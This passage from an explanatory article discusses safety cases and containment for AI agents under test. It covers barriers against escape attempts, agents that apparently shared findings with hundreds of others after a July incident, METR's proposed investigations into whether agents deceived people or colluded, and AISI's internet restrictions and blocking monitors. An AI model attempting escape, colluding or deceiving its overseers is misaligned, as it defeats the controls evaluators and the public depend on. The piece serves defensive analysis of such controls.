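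The argument therefore has to rest mostly on barriers between the agent and the outside world. If one episode in 1,000 includes an escape attempt, and the barriers fail to stop one attempt in 10,000, the expected number of escapes in a million episodes is 0.1. But this calculation treats the attempts as independent. In July, agents shared what they had learned with hundreds of others, so one escape could quickly lead to many others. A safety case for agents that run side by side would have to show that they can't communicate, or assume that they all know whatever one of them finds.

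The argument can also go out of date. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

After an incident, a developer would also have to explain what went wrong before resuming the work. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR also wants to know whether the planned remedies would address the causes. A developer that can't answer these questions has little basis for claiming that the next run will be different. METR admits that a full investigation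 could take weeks or months, a long delay for a company with competitors, so it suggests narrower initial investigations that could establish the basic facts sooner.

A later AISI test shows how cutting off internet access can limit the harm from a setup error. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. A configuration error had given both models more initial access to the network than AISI intended, so the results overstate what they could do from outside. But AISI had run every test with the internet off, so the error didn't expose anyone else's computers.
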